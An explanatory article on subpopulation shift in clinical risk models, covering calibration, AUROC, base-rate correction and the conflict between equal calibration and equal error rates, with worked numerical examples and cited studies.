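# Subpopulation shift in clinical prediction models: why accuracy differs between patient groups

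## What subpopulation shift means for clinical risk models

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as sepsis, hospital admission or death. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that statisticians traditionally wrote these models as regression equations and that developers increasingly use machine learning. Many recent models take their inputs straight from the electronic health record, where a hospital stores diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions and notes.

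Clinical risk models often perform better for some patients than for others. One cause is subpopulation shift, in which the mix of patient groups differs between training and use while each group stays much the same. For example, developers might train a kidney injury model on US veterans, most of them men, and a hospital might then use it on wards where half the patients are women.

### Risk scores, thresholds and measures of accuracy

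Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a typical model from the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. It uses 91 variables, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. It calculates a new risk score for each patient every 24 hours, starting one day after admission.

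A threshold determines which risk scores lead to action. The US Veterans Health Administration ranks more than five million veterans in primary care from 0 to 99 by their predicted risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several of its offices treat a rank of 90 or above as high risk (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*). Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of surgeons who use a model to choose between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour. With a threshold of 10%, the surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who receives the operation she needs. Clinicians from different countries proposed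 thresholds from 5% to 40%.

A hypothetical sepsis model illustrates the usual measures. It scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, and produces 170 alerts at the hospital's threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of patients with the outcome, is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%).

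Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients with the outcome above those without it, whatever the threshold. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c-statistic. If every patient with sepsis is paired with every patient without it, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. Random ranking would give about 0.5. Here there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, and the table shows that the order is right in 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them and wrong in 20 × 90 = 1,800. The order of the remaining pairs depends on the exact scores, which the table doesn't include, so the AUROC lies between 0.72 and 0.98.

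Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, one in ten should have the outcome, and likewise at every other level of risk. In the example, the scores of the 170 patients with alerts should average 47% and those of the other 830 should average 2.4%. A cruder check compares the total number of predicted cases with the number observed. If the scores of the 1,000 patients add up to 150 but only 100 have the outcome, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.67. A ratio close to 1 can still hide errors at particular levels of risk. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found a ratio of 1.01, yet the model overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%.

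A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. For example, dividing every ovarian cancer risk score by 100 would not change the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, but the score of a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall below any sensible threshold.

### The mixture definition

The formal definition treats a patient population as a mixture of groups:

p(x, y) = Σ_g w_g p_g(x, y)

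Here x stands for a patient's recorded characteristics and y for the outcome. The weight w_g is the share of patients in group g, and the weights sum to one. The term p_g(x, y) describes how characteristics and outcomes occur together within group g. Subpopulation shift means that the weights at the time of use differ from those in the training data, while every p_g stays the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) use this definition. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts found in real applications, uses the same formula but calls the components of the mixture "domains".

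Suppose that the 1,000 patients in the table are 800 men and 200 women, with a base rate of 10% in both groups. The model raises an alert for 68 of the 80 men with sepsis, a sensitivity of 85%, but for only 12 of the 20 women with sepsis, a sensitivity of 60%. Specificity is 90% for both. The overall sensitivity of 80% is the average of the two figures with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. At a hospital with 200 men and 800 women, the sensitivity of the same model would be 65%, although nothing about either men or women has changed. (If the base rates differed, each group's weight in this average would be its share of the patients with sepsis.)

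The condition on p_g requires women at the new hospital to resemble women in the training data in their age, illnesses, laboratory values and base rate, and in how these relate to one another. Whether it holds also depends on how one defines the groups. Yang and colleagues allow groups that combine an attribute with the outcome, such as women with sepsis and women without. With these groups, a rise in sepsis among women changes the group weights. If all women form one group, the same rise changes p_g, so it does not count as subpopulation shift.

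A hospital can face subpopulation shift without any change in its patients. Developers usually choose the model with the lowest average error over all training patients, so each group influences the result in proportion to its share. An auditor who then reports sensitivity for women alone is measuring the model's performance in a population where women have a weight of 1 and men have a weight of 0. Yang and colleagues state the general result that the model with the lowest error under the least favourable weights is also the model with the lowest error in its worst group. This is because the average error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it never exceeds the largest of them and equals it when that group has all the weight.

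Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, isolated the effect of group proportions in a simulation. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model that classifies a new case by comparing it with labelled examples. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the examples and two minority groups 5% each, while the test set held all four in equal numbers. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups and was about 31% in the worst one. The median weight the model placed on examples from a case's own group was 0.97 for majority cases and 0.23 for minority cases, so predictions for minority cases were based mostly on the outcomes of other groups. Only the proportions changed in the simulation, and data from real patients would add other differences.

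### Other kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers and medical statisticians use several related terms, which differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | The weights of the groups, w_g | Characteristics and outcomes within each group, p_g(x, y) |
| Covariate shift | Patient characteristics, p(x) | Risk for given characteristics, p(y given x) |
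| Label shift | The base rate, p(y) | Characteristics for a given outcome, p(x given y) |
| Outcome shift | Risk for given characteristics, p(y given x) | In the pure case, patient characteristics, p(x) |
| Change in measurement | The value that staff or machines record for the same patient | The patients themselves |

Cardiovascular care offers an example of covariate shift. A tertiary hospital receives referrals of difficult cases, so it sees more patients with several risk factors than a general practitioner does. Van Amsterdam (2024) writes in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that one may hope that two patients with the same risk factors have the same risk in either place, if enough of those factors are recorded. Differences in patient characteristics are common. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution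 shift* compared three intensive-care datasets and found that between 37% and 60% of 48 measured variables differed strongly between any two sites. That comparison covers only the characteristics, so it cannot show whether the risks also differ.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. This would be pure label shift if malignant tumours looked the same in both settings and benign tumours did too. Each model's AUROC would then also be the same in both settings, because it depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with the outcome and among those without. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93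 elsewhere, which suggests that the characteristics of the tumours differed as well as the proportion that were malignant.

The APACHE III-j model, which US researchers developed to predict death in intensive care, illustrates outcome shift. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model overestimated mortality among Japanese patients more than twofold until researchers recalibrated it with Japanese data. Patients with the same recorded severity evidently had a lower risk of death in Japan. The article distinguishes two forms of outcome shift. In an "event rate shift", the risk rises or falls for all patients with given characteristics, and in a "predictor–outcome association shift", the influence of particular characteristics on risk changes. Despite its name, an event rate shift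 is a form of outcome shift, not label shift.

Changes in equipment or recording can resemble any of these in the data even when the patients stay the same. At one of the Toronto hospitals, the number of recorded tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed. Subasri and colleagues found lower accuracy in several groups after these changes, including a fall of 0.12 in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift. The remedy depends on whether the patients or the measurements changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different. The right correction is to calibrate the measurements. Reweighting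 the training patients, a standard response to a changed patient mix, does not help. Definitions can also change, as when the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria altered which patients count as having sepsis.

Any kind of shift can occur gradually, as drift over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Among 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no systematic decline. The patient population grew older over the decade and more patients had had a recent heart attack, which helps explain the rising predictions. The fall in mortality may be due to improvements in anaesthesia and surgery.

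### Why real cases combine several kinds

Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several components change together more often than not. Part of the reason is mathematical. For a model that does not receive group membership as an input, the risk of a patient with characteristics x is an average over the groups that such a patient might belong to:

p(y given x) = Σ_g P(g given x) p_g(y given x)

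If two groups of patients have identical records but risks of 10% and 20%, and 90% of these patients belong to the first group, their average risk is 11%. If the groups are equally common, it is 15%. A change in the mix of groups therefore looks to the model's users like a change in outcomes for patients with the same records, even though the risk within each group is the same.

The patients monitored by the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alerting system, shifted in a similar way when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the share who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers attribute the higher share to the cancellation of planned surgery and more severe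 illness among the remaining patients. The loss of surgical patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if every patient who triggered an alert had stayed, the earlier 953 daily alerts would be only 14% of the smaller population, but daily alerts rose to 1,363 as patients with COVID-19 were admitted.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. In terms of the formula, many fevers now came from a group in which bacterial sepsis was not the usual cause. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts how many of the additional alerts were false.

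Between 2016 and 2020, the base rate for the veterans' risk score fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and 19 of the inputs, including telehealth use and hospital admissions, shifted markedly. PPV at rank 90 fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Changes in the demographic mix explain little of this decline, because the share of men only went from 92.0% to 90.4% and the share of Black veterans from 17.6% to 18.8%. Sensitivity stayed near 48% and the threshold always selects about the top tenth of veterans, so PPV had to fall roughly in proportion to the base rate. Consistent with this, Kolla and colleagues also found that the decline remained when they retrained the model without the shifted inputs.

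### Case mix, the older medical term

Case mix is an older clinical term for the distribution of patient characteristics and illnesses in a setting. Researchers now define a change in case mix in several ways. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as covariate shift only. Van Amsterdam's definition depends on the direction of cause and effect. It is a change in the distribution of patient characteristics when a model uses them to predict a future event, and a change in how common a disease is when a model infers the disease from its symptoms.

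Subpopulation shift is a change in case mix in which only the proportions of patient groups change. For example, a hospital might treat a larger share of stroke patients than the training hospitals did, with strokes of the same severity. If its strokes are also more severe, the proportion of stroke patients no longer captures the whole difference, though separate proportions for mild and severe stroke might. With finer groups, more of a change in case mix can be described as subpopulation shift, but each group has fewer patients.

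### Four basic types

Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of subpopulation shift. They divide a patient's data x into core features, which reflect the outcome itself, and attributes a, such as sex or the type of scanner. Bayes' theorem then splits the predicted probability into three factors:

P(y given x) = [P(core given y) / P(core)] × [P(a given y, core) / P(a given core)] × P(y)

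The analysis assumes that the first factor stays stable between training and use. Problems arise when the second factor, which concerns the attribute, or the third, the base rate, changes.

A spurious correlation is a correlation between an attribute and the outcome that holds in the training data but not when the model is used. A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays from several sites had an AUROC of 0.78. Its AUROC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, almost chance, when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order. At a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone, much of the model's apparent skill would disappear. Age and sex are harder to classify as core features or attributes. The background of a photograph has no bearing on which animal is in it,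 but age and sex do affect the risk of many diseases, so a correlation between sex and outcome may well hold at the next hospital.

Attribute imbalance means that some groups are much rarer than others in the training data. Developers trained the veterans' risk score on 2016 records from about 5.6 million people. Only 8% were women, but that is still more than 400,000. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the smallest group has 506 of 167,093 training images. These cases need different remedies because the X-ray developers have too few examples of the smallest group, while the developers of the veterans' score have plenty of women in their data and must decide how much weight to give their records.

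Class imbalance is the same problem applied to the outcome. Among 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, 351 (0.21%) had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. A rule that predicted no arrest for anyone would be right for 99.8% of patients but have a sensitivity of zero. The formal definition assumes that, when the model is used, patients with and without the outcome are equally common, and that groups of unequal size in training are equal in size. No cardiology ward has such a mix of patients. For rare outcomes, the definition is best understood as a standard for judging models that gives errors on the few patients with the outcome as much importance as errors on the many without it.

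In attribute generalization, a group is missing from the training data. Examples are children for a model trained on adults, patients with COVID-19 for any sepsis model that predated 2020, and patients at a hospital that contributed no training data. Good performance depends on core features that work the same way in the new group, and developers cannot check this using the training data. In the benchmark, existing training methods helped with some types of shift but not others, and the types can occur together. One of the benchmark's four medical datasets, a collection of chest X-rays from several sites, combines the first three.

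## Theory: what different outcome rates do to a shared model

Many diseases are more common in some patient groups than in others, so the same test result can mean a different risk in each group. A model that does not receive group membership as an input, called a group-blind model, can only predict an average of these risks, and that average depends on the mix of groups in its training data.

### One test in two groups

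Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of patients. The disease's base rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients from each group.

| | A, disease | A, no disease | B, disease | B, no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 160 | 80 | 40 | 95 |
| Negative test | 40 | 720 | 10 | 855 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 50 | 950 |

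In group A, 160 of the 240 patients with a positive test have the disease, a PPV of 67%. In group B the PPV is 30% (40 of 135). A negative test leaves a risk of 5.3% in A and 1.2% in B. Bayes' rule gives the PPV directly from the base rate p:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The test's AUROC is 0.85 in both groups, but its PPV is lower in B. B has fewer sick patients and more healthy ones, so fewer of its alerts are correct and more are false.

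### What a group-blind model learns

Developers fit a group-blind model whose only input is the test result. With enough data, its prediction for a positive test is the share of test-positive training patients who have the disease. The table shows this prediction for different mixes of A and B.

| Training data | Overall base rate | Predicted risk, positive test | Predicted risk, negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
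| A only | 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 18.5% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 12.5% | 53% | 3.1% |
| 10% A, 90% B | 6.5% | 36% | 1.5% |
| B only | 5% | 30% | 1.2% |

With 90% of the training patients from A, the model predicts a 64% risk for every patient with a positive test. This is close to the true risk in A but more than double the true risk in B. An overall check would not reveal the error because, among 10,000 patients with the same mix, the predicted risks add up to 1,850 cases, which matches the actual number. However, the model predicts 1,721 cases in A, where there are 1,800, and 129 in B, where there are 50.

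If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 50%, they will treat 135 of every 1,000 patients in B, and 95 of them will not have the disease. More training data in the same proportions would not help, because the model has already learned the correct average. Training on equal numbers of patients from each group would reduce the error for B from 35 percentage points to 24, but the model would underestimate the risk of A patients with a positive test by 13 points.

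When the smaller group has the higher base rate, the model instead underestimates that group's risk. Suppose only 10% of the training patients come from A. The model now gives A patients with a positive test a risk of 36%, although two in three of them have the disease. At a treatment threshold of 50%, none of them would receive treatment. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) describe how the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes and was developed on a disproportionately White sample, underestimated risk in Black Americans and overestimated it in White Americans. Pooling can produce both errors, but with few Black participants it would raise the predictions for White people only slightly, so the overestimate probably has other causes too.

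Some inputs in real records reveal a patient's group. Suppose that 90% of B patients and 10% of A patients carry a laboratory marker that has nothing to do with the disease, and that developers train on equal numbers from each group. Patients with the marker are 10% A and 90% B, so the model gives them a risk of 36% after a positive test. Patients without it are the opposite mix and get 64%. Most B patients receive a better prediction than the 53% they would get without the marker in the model, but the 10% who lack the marker receive a worse one. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the records identify the group almost perfectly, a group-blind model behaves like a group-aware one, which receives group membership as an input.

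### Correcting for the base rate

If the groups differ only by label shift, a simple formula corrects the predictions. It is easiest to derive with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of that result in sick patients divided by its rate in healthy ones. A positive test in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. In group A the odds before the test are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so a positive test raises them to 2, a risk of 67%. In group B the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.42, a risk of 30%.

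Under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same in every group, and only the starting odds differ. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. If r(x) is the model's prediction for a patient with characteristics x, p the base rate in the training data and p_g the base rate in group g, the corrected risk r_g(x) satisfies

logit r_g(x) = logit r(x) + logit p_g − logit p

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)], the log-odds. The correction therefore adds the same number to the log-odds of every patient in a group. With training data that are 90% A, that number for B is logit 0.05 − logit 0.185 = −2.94 + 1.48 = −1.46. It lowers the 64% prediction to 30% and the 4.8% prediction to 1.2%, both of which are correct for B. For A the number is +0.10, which raises 64% to 67%.

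Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, call this formula well known and apply it to case-control studies, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. In the example, a model trained on such a sample would predict a risk of 89% after a positive test, and the correction for B would again give 30%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that developers often train medical models on more balanced data than the models will encounter in use.

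The formula requires the group's base rate, which a hospital may not know. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it from patients whose outcomes are not yet recorded. One uses the share of patients with a positive result. In B that share is 13.5%, so the base rate p satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.135, which gives p = 5%. The other, the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, starts from the training base rate, corrects every prediction, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new base rate, and repeats. For B the estimate goes from 18.5% to 12.9%, 10.1% and 8.5% in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 5%.

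These estimates are exact only if the model's probabilities are exact. In an experiment with artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers from two classes and tested it on samples in which one class made up 10%. The EM estimate of this base rate was 14.7%, and the estimate from the share of positive results was 18.1%. Correction with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. The error would matter more for the predicted risks, because using a base rate of 14.7% instead of 10% would make every patient's odds 55% too high. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also lists full calibration as a requirement of the EM method.

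A more direct method is to follow a pilot sample of patients until their outcomes are known. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses such a sample to find the single number that, added to every patient's log-odds, makes the average prediction equal the observed rate. For two-year survival, this means waiting two years. The sample must also be large enough to give a precise correction. Among 200 patients from B, chance would typically produce between 4 and 16 cases, so the corrected risk after a positive test could be anywhere from 14% to 41%.

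### When the correction fails

The formula works only under label shift. Flores and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where the features doctors observe reflect an underlying condition whose frequency varies between populations. Diagnosis from symptoms fits this description, but predicting a future event from risk factors often does not, because differences in the risk factors may be what makes the base rates differ. Van Amsterdam shows that, in that case, a model that is well calibrated in one setting remains so when the mix of risk factors changes.

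Applying the correction in that case makes predictions worse. Suppose that, in both groups, people with a certain risk factor have a 32% chance of a heart attack and people without it have a 2% chance. If 60% of A and 10% of B have the risk factor, the base rates are again 20% and 5%. A group-blind model learns the 32% and 2% risks correctly, whatever the training mix. An analyst who saw only the difference in base rates and corrected the predictions for B would lower the predicted risk for B patients with the risk factor from 32% to 10%. Checking calibration within each group first would prevent this mistake.

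The test itself may also work differently in the two groups. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with systolic blood pressure above 140 mm Hg and 17.0 in those with lower pressure. If the base rate were 20% in both groups, a positive test would mean a risk of 49% for patients with high pressure and 81% for the others. The log-odds correction would change nothing, because the base rates are equal. Base rate and test performance can also vary together. The same article describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, some of which showed a link between the two, with specificity falling by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in the base rate.

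A single base rate per group is too crude when the rate varies within the group. If B contains younger and older patients in equal numbers, with base rates of 1% and 9%, the average is 5% and the correction gives both a 30% risk after a positive test. The true risks are 7% for the younger patients and 44% for the older ones. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) instead lets the base rate depend on chosen patient variables and estimates that relationship in the new population with a version of the EM algorithm.

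The correction must also be specific to each group. Developers often recalibrate a model for all patients at once, which can widen the differences in calibration between groups. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) reports that Platt scaling, which fits one curve from scores to probabilities, improved overall calibration but widened these differences between groups defined by sex and by residential instability. A group-specific correction requires the hospital to use group membership, which is contentious when the groups are defined by race.

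### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

The correction also changes who gets treatment. The uncorrected model predicts a 64% risk for patients with a positive test and 4.8% for the rest, so at a threshold of 50% doctors treat everyone with a positive test. Sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90% in both groups. The corrected model predicts a 67% risk for patients with a positive test in A and 30% in B, so doctors treat no one in B. Sensitivity stays at 80% in A but falls to zero in B. The groups no longer have equal error rates, but they now have equal calibration, meaning that a given predicted risk corresponds to the same observed rate in each group.

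Pfohl and colleagues analysed the best possible model under six kinds of difference between groups. Only label shift guaranteed equal error rates, and only for a group-blind model. A group-aware model was well calibrated in every group under all six, but none guaranteed that its error rates would match.

No better model can avoid the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves this for models that divide people into high and low risk. The true positives are a share p × sensitivity of all patients. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the false positives by the share of patients without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate (FPR), which is 1 minus the specificity:

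FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 80%, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.8 = 13.3% in A and 0.053 × 0.667 × 0.8 = 2.8% in B. B could not match A's false positive rate at this PPV by changing its sensitivity, because it would need a sensitivity of 380%.

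By the same equation, equal PPV at equal sensitivity would require an alert to have a likelihood ratio of 6 in A and 28.5 in B. The model would therefore have to separate sick from healthy patients far better in B, where the disease is rare.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for risk scores without any threshold. They ask for three things. The scores should be well calibrated in each group, the average score of people with the outcome should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people without it. Let u be the average score of people without the outcome and v that of people with it. If the scores are well calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p:

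(1 − p)u + pv = p, and therefore u = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v)

Groups A and B can share the same u and v only if 0.25 × (1 − v) equals 0.053 × (1 − v). This requires v = 1 and therefore u = 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone without it scores 0%. In the example, the corrected scores satisfy the equation in each group, but patients with the disease have an average score of 54% in A and 24% in B.

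The proof leaves two exceptions: perfect prediction, which clinical models do not achieve, and equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same score, but a useful model may still fail to meet them, since its AUROC can differ between groups with identical base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates.

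The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates. If a model had a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, base rates of 20% and 18% would produce false positive rates of 13.3% and 11.7%. In an audit with 1,000 patients per group, chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

Both proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both statements. In that analysis, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and sensitivity were the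 same in both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

### Which criterion suits medical decisions

Supporters of equal error rates argue that patients who are ill should have the same chance of a high-risk result whatever their group. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares the sensitivity of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in children, across racial groups for this reason. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing clinical AI, extends the principle to healthy patients, whose chance of a false alarm should not depend on their group either. Chakradeo and colleagues describe the consequences of unequal errors: missed cases go without preventive care, and false alarms waste resources and lead clinicians to ignore warnings.

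The case for calibration starts from the decision whether to treat a patient. A treatment threshold of 50% implies that treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. Among 1,000 patients in group B, treating everyone with a positive test would help 40 and harm 95. Doctors who know that the true risk after a positive test is 30% would treat none of them. This is better for B as a whole, even though all 50 sick patients go untreated. Equal sensitivity would therefore harm the group it is supposed to protect. A more accurate test for B would help the 50 sick patients without this harm. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) makes the general argument that if a model consistently misjudges a group's risk, a fixed threshold leads to too much or too little treatment for that group.

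*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that equalising error rates between groups generally requires sacrificing accuracy, whereas calibration within groups is compatible with accuracy. According to *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a model may have to overestimate or underestimate one group's risk to equalise error rates.

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that the choice depends on the type of decision. They call most treatment decisions non-polar, because the doctor and the patient both want an accurate risk estimate, and overestimates and underestimates both lead to worse care. A decision is polar when patients would always prefer a prediction at one end of the scale. A high score is an advantage when a hospital rations organs, intensive-care beds or places in a disease-management programme, and a disadvantage when an agency uses it to screen for child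 abuse or to decide whether to commit someone involuntarily. In polar decisions, patients have competing claims, and fairness between groups is a separate question from accuracy.

For non-polar decisions, the argument for calibration is stronger, because nobody in B benefits from having their risk overestimated. Pfohl and colleagues give similar conditions, saying that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness when the benefit of treatment rises with risk and there is no limit on how many patients can be treated.

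The second condition fails when places are rationed. Suppose a care programme has 2,000 places for 10,000 patients, 90% of them from A, and every sick patient would benefit equally. The corrected model ranks the 2,160 A patients with a positive test above everyone in B, so all the places go to A, 1,333 of them to people with the disease. The group-blind model gives all 2,295 patients with a positive test the same score, so the hospital has to draw lots. The programme would then reach about 1,290 people with the disease, 35 of them in B. That is about 43 fewer sick patients overall, but sick patients in both groups have the same chance of a place. Probability theory cannot determine whether that equal chance justifies reaching fewer sick patients.

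Errors in the recorded outcome complicate both positions. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* advises against criteria based on error rates when the outcome data may be biased. Calibration has the same problem, because it compares the predictions with the same records.

Audit methods handle this conflict differently. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk*, focus on calibration but write that the choice of criterion depends on the intended clinical use. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, reports several criteria side by side and lets each hospital decide which violations are unacceptable. Chakradeo and colleagues advise clinicians to look for the developers' explanation of why they chose their criterion.

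## Theory: what different patient characteristics do to accuracy

Two groups with the same base rate can have very different AUROCs even if every predicted risk is correct. A model can only separate patients whose risks differ, and patients' characteristics determine how much risk varies within each group.

### Equal base rates, unequal AUROCs

Suppose two new groups, C and D, each have 1,000 patients and a base rate of 30%. In C, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. In D, half have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk. The model predicts each patient's risk exactly.

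| | C, 10% risk | C, 50% risk | D, 25% risk | D, 35% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 50 | 250 | 125 | 175 |
| No outcome | 450 | 250 | 375 | 325 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Each group has 300 patients with the outcome and 700 without, which makes 210,000 pairs. In C, the patient with the outcome has the higher score in 250 × 450 = 112,500 pairs and the lower score in 50 × 250 = 12,500. The other 85,000 pairs are ties and count half. The AUROC is therefore (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000 = 0.74. The same calculation for D gives (65,625 + 51,875) / 210,000 = 0.56, little better than chance.

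No other model with the same inputs could do better for D. Patients at 35% risk have the outcome only slightly more often than patients at 25%, so even the correct ranking puts 40,625 pairs in the wrong order. A general formula holds for any model whose predictions are exactly right:

AUROC = 0.5 + d / [4p(1 − p)]

Here p is the base rate and d is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. If two patients have risks r and s, with r larger, the chance that only the first has the outcome is r(1 − s), and the chance that only the second has it is s(1 − r). These differ by r − s, so averaged over pairs, d is the chance that the ranking is right minus the chance that it is wrong. Dividing d by 2p(1 − p), the chance that exactly one of two patients has the outcome, and halving the result gives the formula. In C, two random patients have the same risk half the time and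 otherwise differ by 40 percentage points, so d is 20 points. In D, d is 5 points.

AUROC also depends on the base rate. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) gives an AUROC of 0.668 for a population with evenly spread risks that average 1%, and 0.507 for one whose risks average 50%. The formula gives the same two figures for risks that run from 0% to 2% and from 49% to 51%. A difference of one percentage point distinguishes patients much better when most have almost no risk than when their risk is about 50%.

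The AUROC reaches 1 only when every patient's risk is either 0% or 100%. According to *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023), the risks then have a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)], where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 30%, that is 46 percentage points, compared with 20 in C and 5 in D.

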